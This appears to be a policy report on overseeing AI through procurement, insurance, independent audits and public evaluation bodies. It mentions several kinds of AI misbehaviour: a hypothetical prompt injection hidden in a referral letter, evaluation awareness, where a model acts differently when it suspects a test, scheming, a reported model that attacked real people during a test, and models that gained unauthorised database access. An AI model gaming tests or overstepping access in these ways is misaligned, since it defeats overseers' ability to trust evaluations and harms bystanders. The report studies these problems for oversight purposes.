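# Procurement, insurance, independent evaluation and published testing as ways to oversee AI without a treaty

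## What oversight capacity is and how it can grow without a treaty

Oversight capacity is an organisation's ability to find out what an artificial intelligence (AI) system does, judge whether that is acceptable, and act on the judgement. Governments need it to enforce AI laws, hospitals and banks need it before they hand work to an AI product, and insurers need it before they agree to cover damage caused by one. Outsiders now check AI systems less rigorously than they check consumer goods, company accounts or food supply chains, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent inspection of the leading AI companies.

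States could try to change that by treaty. A single country or market can also do a good deal by itself, through conditions in purchase contracts, insurance, evaluation bodies independent of the developers, and published tests in which someone tries to make a system fail. Each of these is a lever, meaning an institutional arrangement within one country or market that raises oversight capacity without a treaty.

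### Three abilities, and who needs them

The definition above is a working one, and other writers define oversight capacity differently. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens to oversight when AI companies let AI do their research. It defines oversight capacity as the ability to understand the research process, which takes expertise, and the resources to control it, such as staff time and monitoring tools. The working definition covers any AI system and treats judging as a separate ability. Someone may know that a system errs in one case out of 200 but not whether that rate is tolerable, because judging that requires a standard, which somebody has to set.

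Capacity is also different from oversight. Chan and colleagues point out that an organisation with the right experts and tools may still skip a check because it costs money, or out of negligence. They define the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight an organisation needs and the oversight it achieves. If a company doubles its reviewers while its AI systems triple the volume of code, it has more capacity but a wider oversight gap.

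Governments, insurers, deployers (organisations that use an AI system in their own work or products) and the boards of frontier developers (companies that build general-purpose models at or near the best available capability) all have some capacity to oversee AI. Each lacks something different. A government can impose fines and bans, but often cannot see what happens inside the company. A deployer sees the product in use every day and can refuse to renew the contract, but may employ nobody who could test it properly. Insurers have long experience in judging risk, but they rely mostly on records of past losses, and few exist for AI. A developer's board can ask for almost anything and can stop a release, but its information comes through managers with a launch date to meet, and Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early.

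### The information problem

A frontier developer knows how it trained a model, how the model did on internal tests and what has recently gone wrong. Buyers, insurers and citizens know only what the company publishes and what they can learn by using the product. Published material rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, whether the result holds in other settings, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

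*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), argues that neither encouragement from insurers nor voluntary reporting schemes will get developers to share near-misses that could hurt their reputation, so governments will have to make some disclosure compulsory. It also cites evidence that some insurers have helped policyholders conceal damning information to protect them from lawsuits.

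The market also suffers when buyers cannot tell careful developers from careless ones. A careful developer pays for testing and safeguards, while a careless one can spend less and make the same claims. The careful firm then has higher costs but no advantage with buyers, a problem economists call adverse selection.

Outsiders know least about systems that a company uses only in-house. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), whether a law covers a developer may depend on the computing power behind its models, their capabilities and their uses, but the regulator has no authority to demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies. A duty to register solves this problem because the developer must come forward first. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, contains no such duty.

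Making companies publish everything would not be enough. Some details should stay secret, since a full description of a safeguard can help people defeat it, and others mean little to anyone but an expert. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes a further problem, starting with COMPAS, a program that US courts use in sentencing. COMPAS is opaque because its maker keeps it a trade secret, and an order to disclose could fix that. With frontier AI, the paper argues, disclosure stops solving the problem as the system's abilities surpass those of the people who check it. The comparison rests on six governance arrangements and cannot separate the effect of AI capability from the effect of immature institutions, so it is suggestive at best. But developers do not fully understand the systems they build, so a regulator who received all their files would still have the same gaps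 in knowledge and would need people who can run their own tests to fill them.

### Evaluation, audit and certification

The names for the different kinds of check overlap, so a hypothetical case helps to tell them apart. A hospital is about to buy an AI agent that reads referral letters, books appointments and copies each patient's allergies into the record.

An evaluation measures or analyses some property of a system or of the organisation that runs it. Here, someone might give the agent 10,000 old letters and count how often it leaves out an allergy, which gives an error rate for ordinary use. In an adversarial evaluation, also called red teaming, evaluators try to make the system fail or cause harm. They might hide an instruction in a letter telling the agent to move one patient to the front of the queue, to test what a determined person can make it do. A failed attack doesn't prove that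 the agent is secure, because a cleverer one may succeed.

In an audit, an outside party uses non-public information to check a company's claims, systems and practices against a stated standard. An auditor of the hospital's supplier would read internal test logs and interview staff to establish whether the supplier retests the agent after every update, as it promises in its brochure. Brundage and colleagues call confirming a specific claim like this verification, and the audits they describe combine verification with evaluation. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels to express how much confidence an audit warrants.

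Certification is a formal declaration that a product or an organisation meets a named standard, so its value depends on that standard. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) notes that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, specifies the policies, processes and documentation that an organisation should maintain. A supplier certified against it has shown that it runs its AI work in an orderly way, but the hospital cannot learn from the certificate how often the agent omits an allergy.

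Researchers don't agree on what counts as an AI "audit." *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves the word for checks on the technology and prefers "assurance" for checks on both technology and process, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on audits of whole AI systems, applies a stricter test, expecting an independent auditor, systematic adherence to a standard or certification, and an examination of the system as a whole. Fewer than 5% of the studies it reviewed refer to any established standard or certification, and more than 66% of the audits are concepts or proposals. A buyer who sees "audit" in a brochure therefore has good reason to ask who carried it out, against what standard, and with what access.

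### Four levers

Independent evaluation bodies test AI systems without answering to the companies that build them. Some are government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Brundage and colleagues report that these two have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Other evaluators are private, and a government may license or designate them.

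In adversarial testing, testers try to break a system. If they publish the results, one test can serve a thousand buyers, few of whom could have paid for it alone, and other testers can repeat it. Attackers can read the results too, so the testers have to decide how much detail to publish.

A procurement condition is a requirement that a seller must meet to win or keep a contract. The buyer may ask for test results, prompt notice of incidents or a right to inspect, and the seller agrees because it wants the sale. Governments are large buyers, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that they write audit requirements into their purchasing, with the strictest requirements for fields such as health and defence. A buyer can set these conditions without waiting for an AI law.

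An insurer takes on losses that a company would otherwise bear when its AI system does damage, so it has a financial reason to want the company to be careful. It can demand safeguards, refuse cover, or base the premium (the price of the policy) on the quality of the company's audits. Scholars have noted that insurers sometimes act as private regulators in this way. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines the conditions under which they do, using frontier AI as its test case. Some insurers currently exclude AI-related harms altogether because the risks are so new and poorly understood.

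Evaluation bodies and published tests mainly produce evidence, while procurement and insurance mainly attach consequences to it, such as a lost sale or a higher premium. These functions can overlap. A contract can also require a seller to hand over test results, and an evaluation body with the power to hold back a model could impose consequences itself. Brundage and colleagues hold that frontier AI safety requires standards, incentives to follow them, and evidence that companies do follow them. Neither kind of lever automatically produces standards, but a contract or an insurance policy often supplies one because somebody has to write down what the seller must achieve.

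The hospital example shows what happens when evidence has no consequences. An independent laboratory tests the agent and reports that it drops the allergy from one letter in 200. The hospital handles 400 letters a day that mention an allergy, so two patients a day end up with a wrong record. But the hospital's three-year contract does not mention test results, the supplier does not owe it a correction, and the hospital's insurer charges the same premium either way. The safety officer can read the report and raise concerns, and bad publicity may eventually persuade the supplier to act, but nothing obliges it to.

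Now suppose the hospital and its insurer can impose consequences but lack evidence to act on. The contract lets the hospital leave if the agent proves unsafe, and the insurer gives a discount for responsible use of AI, but nobody has tested the agent. The supplier ticks every box on the insurer's questionnaire, so the hospital gets its discount. The hospital doesn't use the exit clause, because the missing allergies look like ordinary clerical errors.

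The arrangement begins to work when the contract requires the agent to pass an independent test before it starts work and after each major update, and lets the hospital suspend payment if it fails. To pass, the agent may drop no more than one allergy in 10,000 letters, which at 400 letters a day allows about one wrong record every 25 days. Somebody at the hospital has to decide that this error rate is acceptable, and somebody has to be willing to switch the agent off if it fails a test, even during a winter backlog.

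### Where the subject ends, and why people do not wait for a treaty

A treaty binds states to one another, while a statute, contract or insurance policy binds parties within one jurisdiction or market. These domestic tools don't need a foreign government's signature, but their reach over foreign developers is limited. The European Union's AI Act applies in 27 countries whose union rests on treaties, but it belongs with the domestic tools because it binds companies that supply a single market. ISO/IEC 42001 also belongs with them, since it has international authors but binds no one until a law or contract invokes it. A hotline between two governments belongs with treaties, even if no court could enforce it.

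Agreements between states come slowly, as diplomacy between the United States and China in late 2026 illustrates. In September the White House announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", its preferred term for AI, and a channel to communicate about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. By November the plan was for the dialogue to include sharing testing methods as well, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

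Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen that month. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement may matter a great deal in a crisis, but it gives a hospital or its insurer no new way to check an AI product.

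AI systems change within months, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. A buyer can rewrite its conditions at the next contract renewal. Legislatures are slower than buyers but can still move faster than diplomats. In the year after California passed SB 53, New York and Illinois followed with similar frameworks.

AI has also begun to cause real harm. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California should implement its AI law, SB 53, reports that models have found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. It describes an evidence dilemma for policymakers, who may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to address this by requiring companies to disclose how they manage risk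 and giving public bodies the power to check what they say, so that later rules can rest on better evidence.

Such tools could eventually support treaties. Rival governments are unlikely to let each other inspect their AI companies closely, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could instead confirm that each side keeps its promises. This would require "treaty-grade verification", meaning audits that stay reliable even if the audited party takes every opportunity to deceive. In January 2026 they judged that such audits were not yet feasible.

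## What makes an AI audit worth relying on

Audit quality is how reliably an audit separates safe systems and practices from unsafe ones. Suppose 100 suppliers each sell an AI agent to hospitals, and 20 of the agents are unsafe. A lenient auditor passes all 80 safe agents and 15 of the unsafe ones. A hospital that picks at random from the approved list then has a 16% chance of getting an unsafe agent, hardly better than the 20% chance without an audit. A stricter auditor wrongly fails four safe agents but passes only two unsafe ones, so the hospital's risk falls to under 3%. The two auditors' certificates may look identical, so the hospital has to ask how the auditor worked.

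### What audit quality depends on

Access comes first, because an auditor can't judge what it can't see. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. With this "black-box" access, the auditor sends the model inputs and reads the outputs. "White-box" access lets the auditor examine the model's internal workings, including its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. "Gray-box" access lies between the two. To estimate the damage a model could do if its safeguards failed, the auditor needs a version without safeguards. To learn whether the company follows its own rules, the auditor needs decision logs, incident reports and time with the staff. Companies have good reason to guard much of this material, but auditors can examine it on company premises or on monitored devices. If a company refuses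 access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against the company, as financial auditors do.

Competence matters most in red teaming, because a buyer learns very little when a weak team fails to break a system. Few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop them. One organisation may not have experts in biological weapons, network security and corporate governance, so Brundage and colleagues propose a lead auditor who hires specialists and takes responsibility for the whole audit.

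An auditor is independent if it loses nothing by reporting bad news. Letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly undermined that independence in other industries.

An otherwise excellent audit can be unreliable if its scope is too narrow. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating one part of a company as if it represented the whole. An auditor might examine a well-behaved public chatbot but not a riskier internal tool, or test the chatbot with different filters from those customers get. A model that refuses harmful requests in conversation may still do harm inside an agent that chains many actions together. A company may also secure its product well but its research servers badly, so that a thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor assessed.

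Apollo Research, which evaluates frontier models, expects that testing only the finished model will not be enough to assess scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. It wants outsiders to examine the training run as well, including earlier versions of the model and how the developer responded to warning signs.

A sound method measures what it is meant to measure, under conditions that resemble real use. The auditor should choose its own measures, record its questions and pass marks before it sees any results, and stop the developer from training the model on the test material. Another auditor with the same access should be able to repeat the work. The field lacks technical standards for such tests, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that this makes results from different assessors hard to compare.

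Finally, a report needs to be current, meaning that it still describes the system in use.

Strength in one of these respects doesn't make up for weakness in another. A skilled team with full access to the wrong model will produce a detailed, accurate report that misleads readers about the company.

### Four levels of assurance

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose show how much an audit's conclusions depend on the auditor's own evidence and how much on the company's claims. They grade confidence in those conclusions rather than safety, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

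At AAL-1, "limited assurance", the auditor typically spends a few weeks on one system. It queries several versions of the model, switches safety filters on and off, and reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text the model writes before answering. It also sees a few internal documents, but it takes the company's statements about training and internal practice largely on trust. The auditor could report finding no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks, but it could not say whether the company runs a more dangerous model in-house.

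An AAL-2 audit ("moderate assurance") takes months and relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor can remove every safeguard, read the company's full safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough), sample the training logs and interview staff in several departments. The auditor can also repeat some of the company's tests to find out whether it published only flattering results, and checks that the model examined is the one customers receive. The auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

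At AAL-3, "high assurance", auditors stay for years, with white-box access to all models and authority to examine any system, process or decision. They see major training runs and releases as they happen. They still have to trust that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Someone who believed the company would exploit every chance to cheat would not rely on their findings when the stakes were very high.

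AAL-4, "very high assurance", is meant to satisfy even that sceptic. Several teams that share no tools or suppliers work in parallel, make unannounced visits and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. They still have to assume that well-studied cryptography is secure and that nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat.

| Level | Length of audit | Rough cost | When feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
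|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Possibly several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027, if large investments began soon |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Possibly several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027, on the same condition |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier AI because auditors can already do it and even a short outside examination adds something to a company's self-assessment. They say the first audits at this level include a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models. They concede that some other professions would not call such a limited engagement an audit.

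They want audits of the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. One possible definition of this group is any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the best available. The newest and most capable systems are the least well understood, and an auditor who takes the company's word for most things will probably miss negligence. The two-tier recommendation seems sensible, as long as buyers ask which level an audit reached.

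The two highest levels are out of reach largely because an auditor would have to know that nothing is missing. An employee can disable a safety feature in a moment or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Auditors could look for hidden training runs by comparing a company's computing power with the work it declares, but this is technically hard. They would also have to monitor the company continuously, because a clean result doesn't rule out a later change.

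Closer auditing exposes more confidential information. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing anything else, but they need too much computing power to be practical at this scale. Anthropic and UK AISI have tested a secure environment in which neither the evaluator nor the developer has to reveal its material to the other, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

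Simpler measures may arrive sooner. American regulators already place inspectors inside large banks and nuclear plants, and Brundage and colleagues suggest similarly embedding auditors in AI companies. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes a first pilot with OpenAI, intended to lead to independent evaluators working inside the developer and testing its safety claims. However, continuous oversight requires AI systems that people can monitor, and UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

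### When the audited company pays

In most audit markets the audited company chooses the auditor and pays the fee, an arrangement called "auditee pays". This can bias findings without a bribe or even an explicit request. Clients leave strict auditors for lenient ones, so a reputation for leniency brings in work. Paying the same fee whatever the findings doesn't solve the problem, because the auditor still hopes to be hired again.

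In frontier AI, the auditor also depends on the developer for access. An evaluator that falls out with a developer may lose all access to the unreleased models and internal records it needs for its work, whereas a food-testing laboratory that loses a client can buy the product in a shop and keep testing it.

The best evidence on whether changing auditors' incentives makes audits more honest comes from audits of factory pollution in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state. Since 1996, the state's most polluting plants had been required to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the regulator.

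The system's rules included many safeguards. The regulator certified audit teams and could decertify any that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned roughly half of them to new rules and left the rest under the old ones. For the plants under the new rules, they assigned auditors by lottery and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat visits received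 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and suspiciously many readings fell just below it. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not simply come from hiring better auditors.

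Plants under the new rules also polluted less, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations below those of the other plants six months after the last audits. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and air pollution barely changed. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones and remained over the limit. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator usually threatened closure or cut off utilities when a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but rarely did so for small breaches. A few extremely dirty plants influence the average, and when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

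The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that the engineers who repeated the readings might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

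### Whether the Gujarat result carries over to AI

The argument from Gujarat to AI needs several premises, and they are not equally secure.

AI auditors have a reason to please the companies they audit, and probably a stronger one than the auditors in Gujarat, who could replace a lost plant with another. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, as warnings of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI auditors could end up in the same position, because frontier developers are few and large.

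A lottery also needs enough qualified auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year, and more wanted to join the new scheme than it had room for. If only two teams can competently test a model's knowledge of biological weapons, a lottery between them achieves less. But it would still prevent the developer from dismissing an auditor for an unwelcome finding, which may be the more important benefit.

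Pooling fees looks easier because it needs no technical breakthrough, but contributions would have to be compulsory. If five developers funded a pool equally, any one of them could remove a fifth of its income by leaving. A flat fee is also less suitable for AI audits than it was in Gujarat, where auditors made similar visits to similar plants. An AI auditor may discover halfway through that a problem needs another two months, and a flat fee would reward the auditor for stopping early.

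The premise about re-inspection is the weakest. The engineers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants as the auditor, at the same outlet and with the same equipment, so a large and repeated gap between the two sets of readings was good evidence of false reporting. AI audits have no comparable standard measurement. If two red teams attack a model and only one breaks in, the other may have been dishonest, less skilled or unlucky. Paying auditors to agree could do harm by encouraging them to run the same conventional tests and avoid unusual ones that might uncover something new.

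An inspector could still repeat the more mechanical parts of an audit, such as running the same test on a saved copy of the model. Duflo and colleagues mention another option from economic theory, Rahman's (2012) proposal that a supervisor secretly change something and see whether the person responsible for watching it reports the change. For AI, a supervising body could give auditors a model with a planted flaw. The body would then know the right answer, as the engineers in Gujarat did, but it would learn only whether auditors catch the kinds of flaws that somebody had thought to plant.

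Statistics will help less in detecting false AI audits than they did in Gujarat, where hundreds of pollution audits made it easy to spot the cluster of readings just under the limit. Half a dozen AI audits a year, each with a different scope, would not reveal a similar pattern.

The emissions result also depended on a regulator that punished the worst offenders. Frontier AI has few substantive legal standards for a regulator to enforce.

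The Gujarat results therefore give good reason to distrust having audited companies pay their own auditors in AI, but much weaker reason to expect that the same reforms would cut false reports by 80% there.

### Other remedies, and an auditor of auditors

Some safeguards don't need a large market. A cooling-off period bars people from moving between an auditor and its clients for a set time, so that nobody softens a report in the hope of a job. Because frontier AI experts are so scarce, a long ban could leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues would therefore let recent employees of AI companies take narrow technical roles in an audit but not lead it. They also say lead auditors should own no shares in the companies they audit.

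Other professions limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client, typically to 10% or 15% of annual fees. To stay under 15%, a firm needs at least seven clients of equal size. A firm that audits only frontier developers may struggle to find seven, so it would need other business or a looser limit. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues wanted to see progress towards such payment models by the end of 2026.

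They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit corporation that the United States created through the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, after the Enron scandal. The PCAOB decides who may audit listed companies, investigates bad audits and imposes fines. An AI counterpart would inspect auditors' work, withdraw credentials from those who fell short, and write standards for governments to approve. Unlike a government department, it could pay salaries high enough to attract experts whom AI companies also want to hire. To keep any one interest from capturing it, several governments would appoint board members, many of them from outside the AI and auditing industries.

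Financial auditing is a mixed precedent. The 2002 law added supervision but left companies paying their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but the reform did not include this. Conflicts of interest have persisted, and auditors' focus on procedure can lead them to miss larger problems. A body that supervised AI auditors would probably catch careless work, but supervision alone would not remove the auditors' incentive to be lenient with the companies that pay them.

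The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises a US executive order under which the director of the National Security Agency both sets a classified standard for AI models and decides which models meet it. With one official in both roles, no outside expert is positioned to catch a mistake. An auditor of auditors that wrote standards and also judged compliance would face a similar objection unless someone else could review its decisions. The federation would have federally funded research centres assess the models. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money.

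### Results that go stale

Even an honest and thorough audit describes a system at one moment. Suppose the hospital's AI agent passes its audit in March. In April the supplier connects it to the email system and relaxes a filter that was blocking too many legitimate messages. The underlying model hasn't changed, but the agent can now send a patient's records to the wrong address, a failure the auditor had no reason to test for.

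Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a company as often as it tends to change. Auditors might review its management and safety culture once or twice a year, examine each new model or serious incident as it arises, and use automated tools to monitor the settings of live systems continuously. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and would lapse or drop to a lower grade when one of them changed materially. Similarly, an aviation organisation must already ask for its certificate to be amended if changes mean that it no longer meets the requirements.

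It is hard to decide which changes are material. If every adjustment voided a certificate, a company that updates its product weekly could never keep one, because an AAL-2 audit takes months. If only a new model counted, the hospital's supplier could connect the agent to email without telling anyone. Financial auditors have thresholds for what counts as material, but AI auditors have not yet agreed on any. Until they do, a buyer can at least ask which version the auditor examined and whether anything has changed since.

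### Models that suspect a test

Plants in Gujarat knew in advance when an auditor would visit, so they could run their pollution controls on that day and switch them off afterwards. An AI model can create a similar problem if it recognises a test and behaves differently as a result. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness".

Evaluation awareness has become common in the newest models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) writes that Anthropic reported signs of it in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. In these transcripts the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let that affect a real choice. The share for three earlier Claude models was between 32% and 36%. The figure is an estimate because it depends on how another AI model scored evidence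 about the model's internal activity. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic did not report how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. Without that, a reader can't tell whether to discount the audit's findings slightly or heavily.

Evaluation awareness weakens good results more than bad ones, because a model that behaves well in a test may be safe or may just suspect that it is being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the UK AISI test it was taking. In replications, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and its justifications were invalid. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model believes nothing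 is real.

An auditor who cannot make its tests look like ordinary use can try to examine the model's internals. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluation awareness increasingly affects tests for deception and similar behaviour, and that evaluators therefore need deeper access. Anthropic's own figure illustrates this, because an auditor who saw only the model's answers and written reasoning could not have produced it. AAL-1 is therefore a weaker baseline than it looked in January 2026, at least for questions about how a model tends to behave. Evaluation awareness matters less for findings that a model can do something dangerous, since a successful demonstration is convincing whether or not the model was aware of the test.

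### When the developer can block publication

If an audit contract forbids publication without the developer's consent, the developer can keep unfavourable findings from the public. This is true even when the auditors are expert, have white-box access, own no shares in the developer and are paid by an independent fund.

This could still be an excellent audit for the developer's board, because the directors read the full report despite the veto. But a hospital or an insurer sees only what the developer releases. A favourable report may be entirely accurate, but if no report appears, they can't tell whether the developer suppressed a bad one or never commissioned an audit.

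The veto also lets a developer commission audits until one passes its system. Suppose any one competent team has a 20% chance of passing an unsafe system. If the developer hires three teams whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes the system is 49%. The developer can then publish the favorable report and withhold the others. The published result is much less reliable than it appears, even though every auditor worked honestly.

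Auditors may also be less than fully candid, because a team that wants its work to be read has a reason to soften a conclusion until the developer will release it, even if the team will be paid either way.

A high assurance level doesn't guarantee that the reader will learn of a bad result. At AAL-3, an oversight body must receive the unredacted report, so someone outside the company would know. Brundage and colleagues describe no equivalent requirement at AAL-2, so an auditor could do everything required at that level and its findings could still be kept secret.

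To protect sensitive details without hiding the conclusion, Brundage and colleagues propose letting the company publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. Disputes about redaction would go to arbitration. Announcing each audit before anyone knows the result would also help, because outsiders would notice if the report never came. If a supplier has kept its veto and won't disclose how many audits it commissioned, a favourable report is evidence that one team was satisfied, but the hospital can't know how many others were not.

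## Public authorities that test AI models

A government tester doesn't depend on fees from the companies it examines, so it avoids the conflict of interest that weakens most private audits. But developers may decide what it can see, and its staff answer to politicians, who may want a model released quickly or held back for reasons unrelated to safety.

An evaluation authority is a public body that tests AI models or designates them for special handling. Its usefulness depends on whether it can obtain access to a model, test it, publish the findings, and impose consequences such as a fine or a delay. Suppose an authority discovers that a new model can break into hospital networks. If it can't publish the finding, hospitals won't know about the threat. If it can publish but can't delay the model's release, hospitals may be warned only on the day attackers get the model. An authority that can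 ban models but can't test them has to rely on tips and what the developer tells it.

Each power can rest on law or on the developer's consent. This makes little difference until a developer refuses.

### UK AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office

UK AISI belongs to Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government set it up in 2023 without legislation, so it can test only what developers agree to share. It publishes many of its findings. It can't fine a developer or delay a release, so its work has an effect only if developers fix what it finds or if ministers and buyers act on it. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the allocation for CAISI, its US counterpart, at $10 million a year. The report says this is about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, which implies that UK AISI receives roughly $80 million a year.

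CAISI is an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the US Department of Commerce. It also relies on developers' consent, and its 2025 mandate includes setting up voluntary agreements with them, according to a summary by SSTI, a US non-profit that follows innovation policy. The Department of Commerce also gave it the job of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This job may conflict with examining the same industry at home. In May 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the centre as a place to find out whether a model is safe and promised not to regulate, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

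The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and has legal powers over developers that the British and American bodies lack. Article 52 of the AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model reaches the threshold for "systemic risk". Under Article 92, the office can evaluate a model to check compliance if the developer's documents leave doubt, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint outside experts for this and demand access to the model, including its source code, but it has to state its reasons and set a deadline.

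A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also ask a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine it for not complying. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine. The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began only in August 2026, and the Act doesn't require developers to get the office's approval before launching a model.

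| Power | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | By agreement | By agreement | By legal demand, backed by fines |
| Testing | Own staff | Own staff, joined by other agencies | Own staff or appointed experts |
| Publication | Publishes many findings | Reportedly paused reports on models in June 2026 | Must protect confidential information |
| Consequences | None of its own | None of its own | Commission can fine, or seek restriction or recall |

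### The American scheme, from 2024 to late 2026

CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, made the first American agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the early agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

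On 5 May 2026 CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with weakened safeguards or none. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. CAISI gets much better access than most outside evaluators, but developers grant it voluntarily.

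By then the White House was already preparing to go further. In April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Officials drafted an executive order and invited technology executives to watch the president sign it in May. The White House cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, its former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Tillipman (2026) recounts in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that some critics feared the order would slow American developers in their race with China, while others worried that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement. Twelve days after the cancellation, Trump signed a revised version that cut the government's access period from 90 days to 30.

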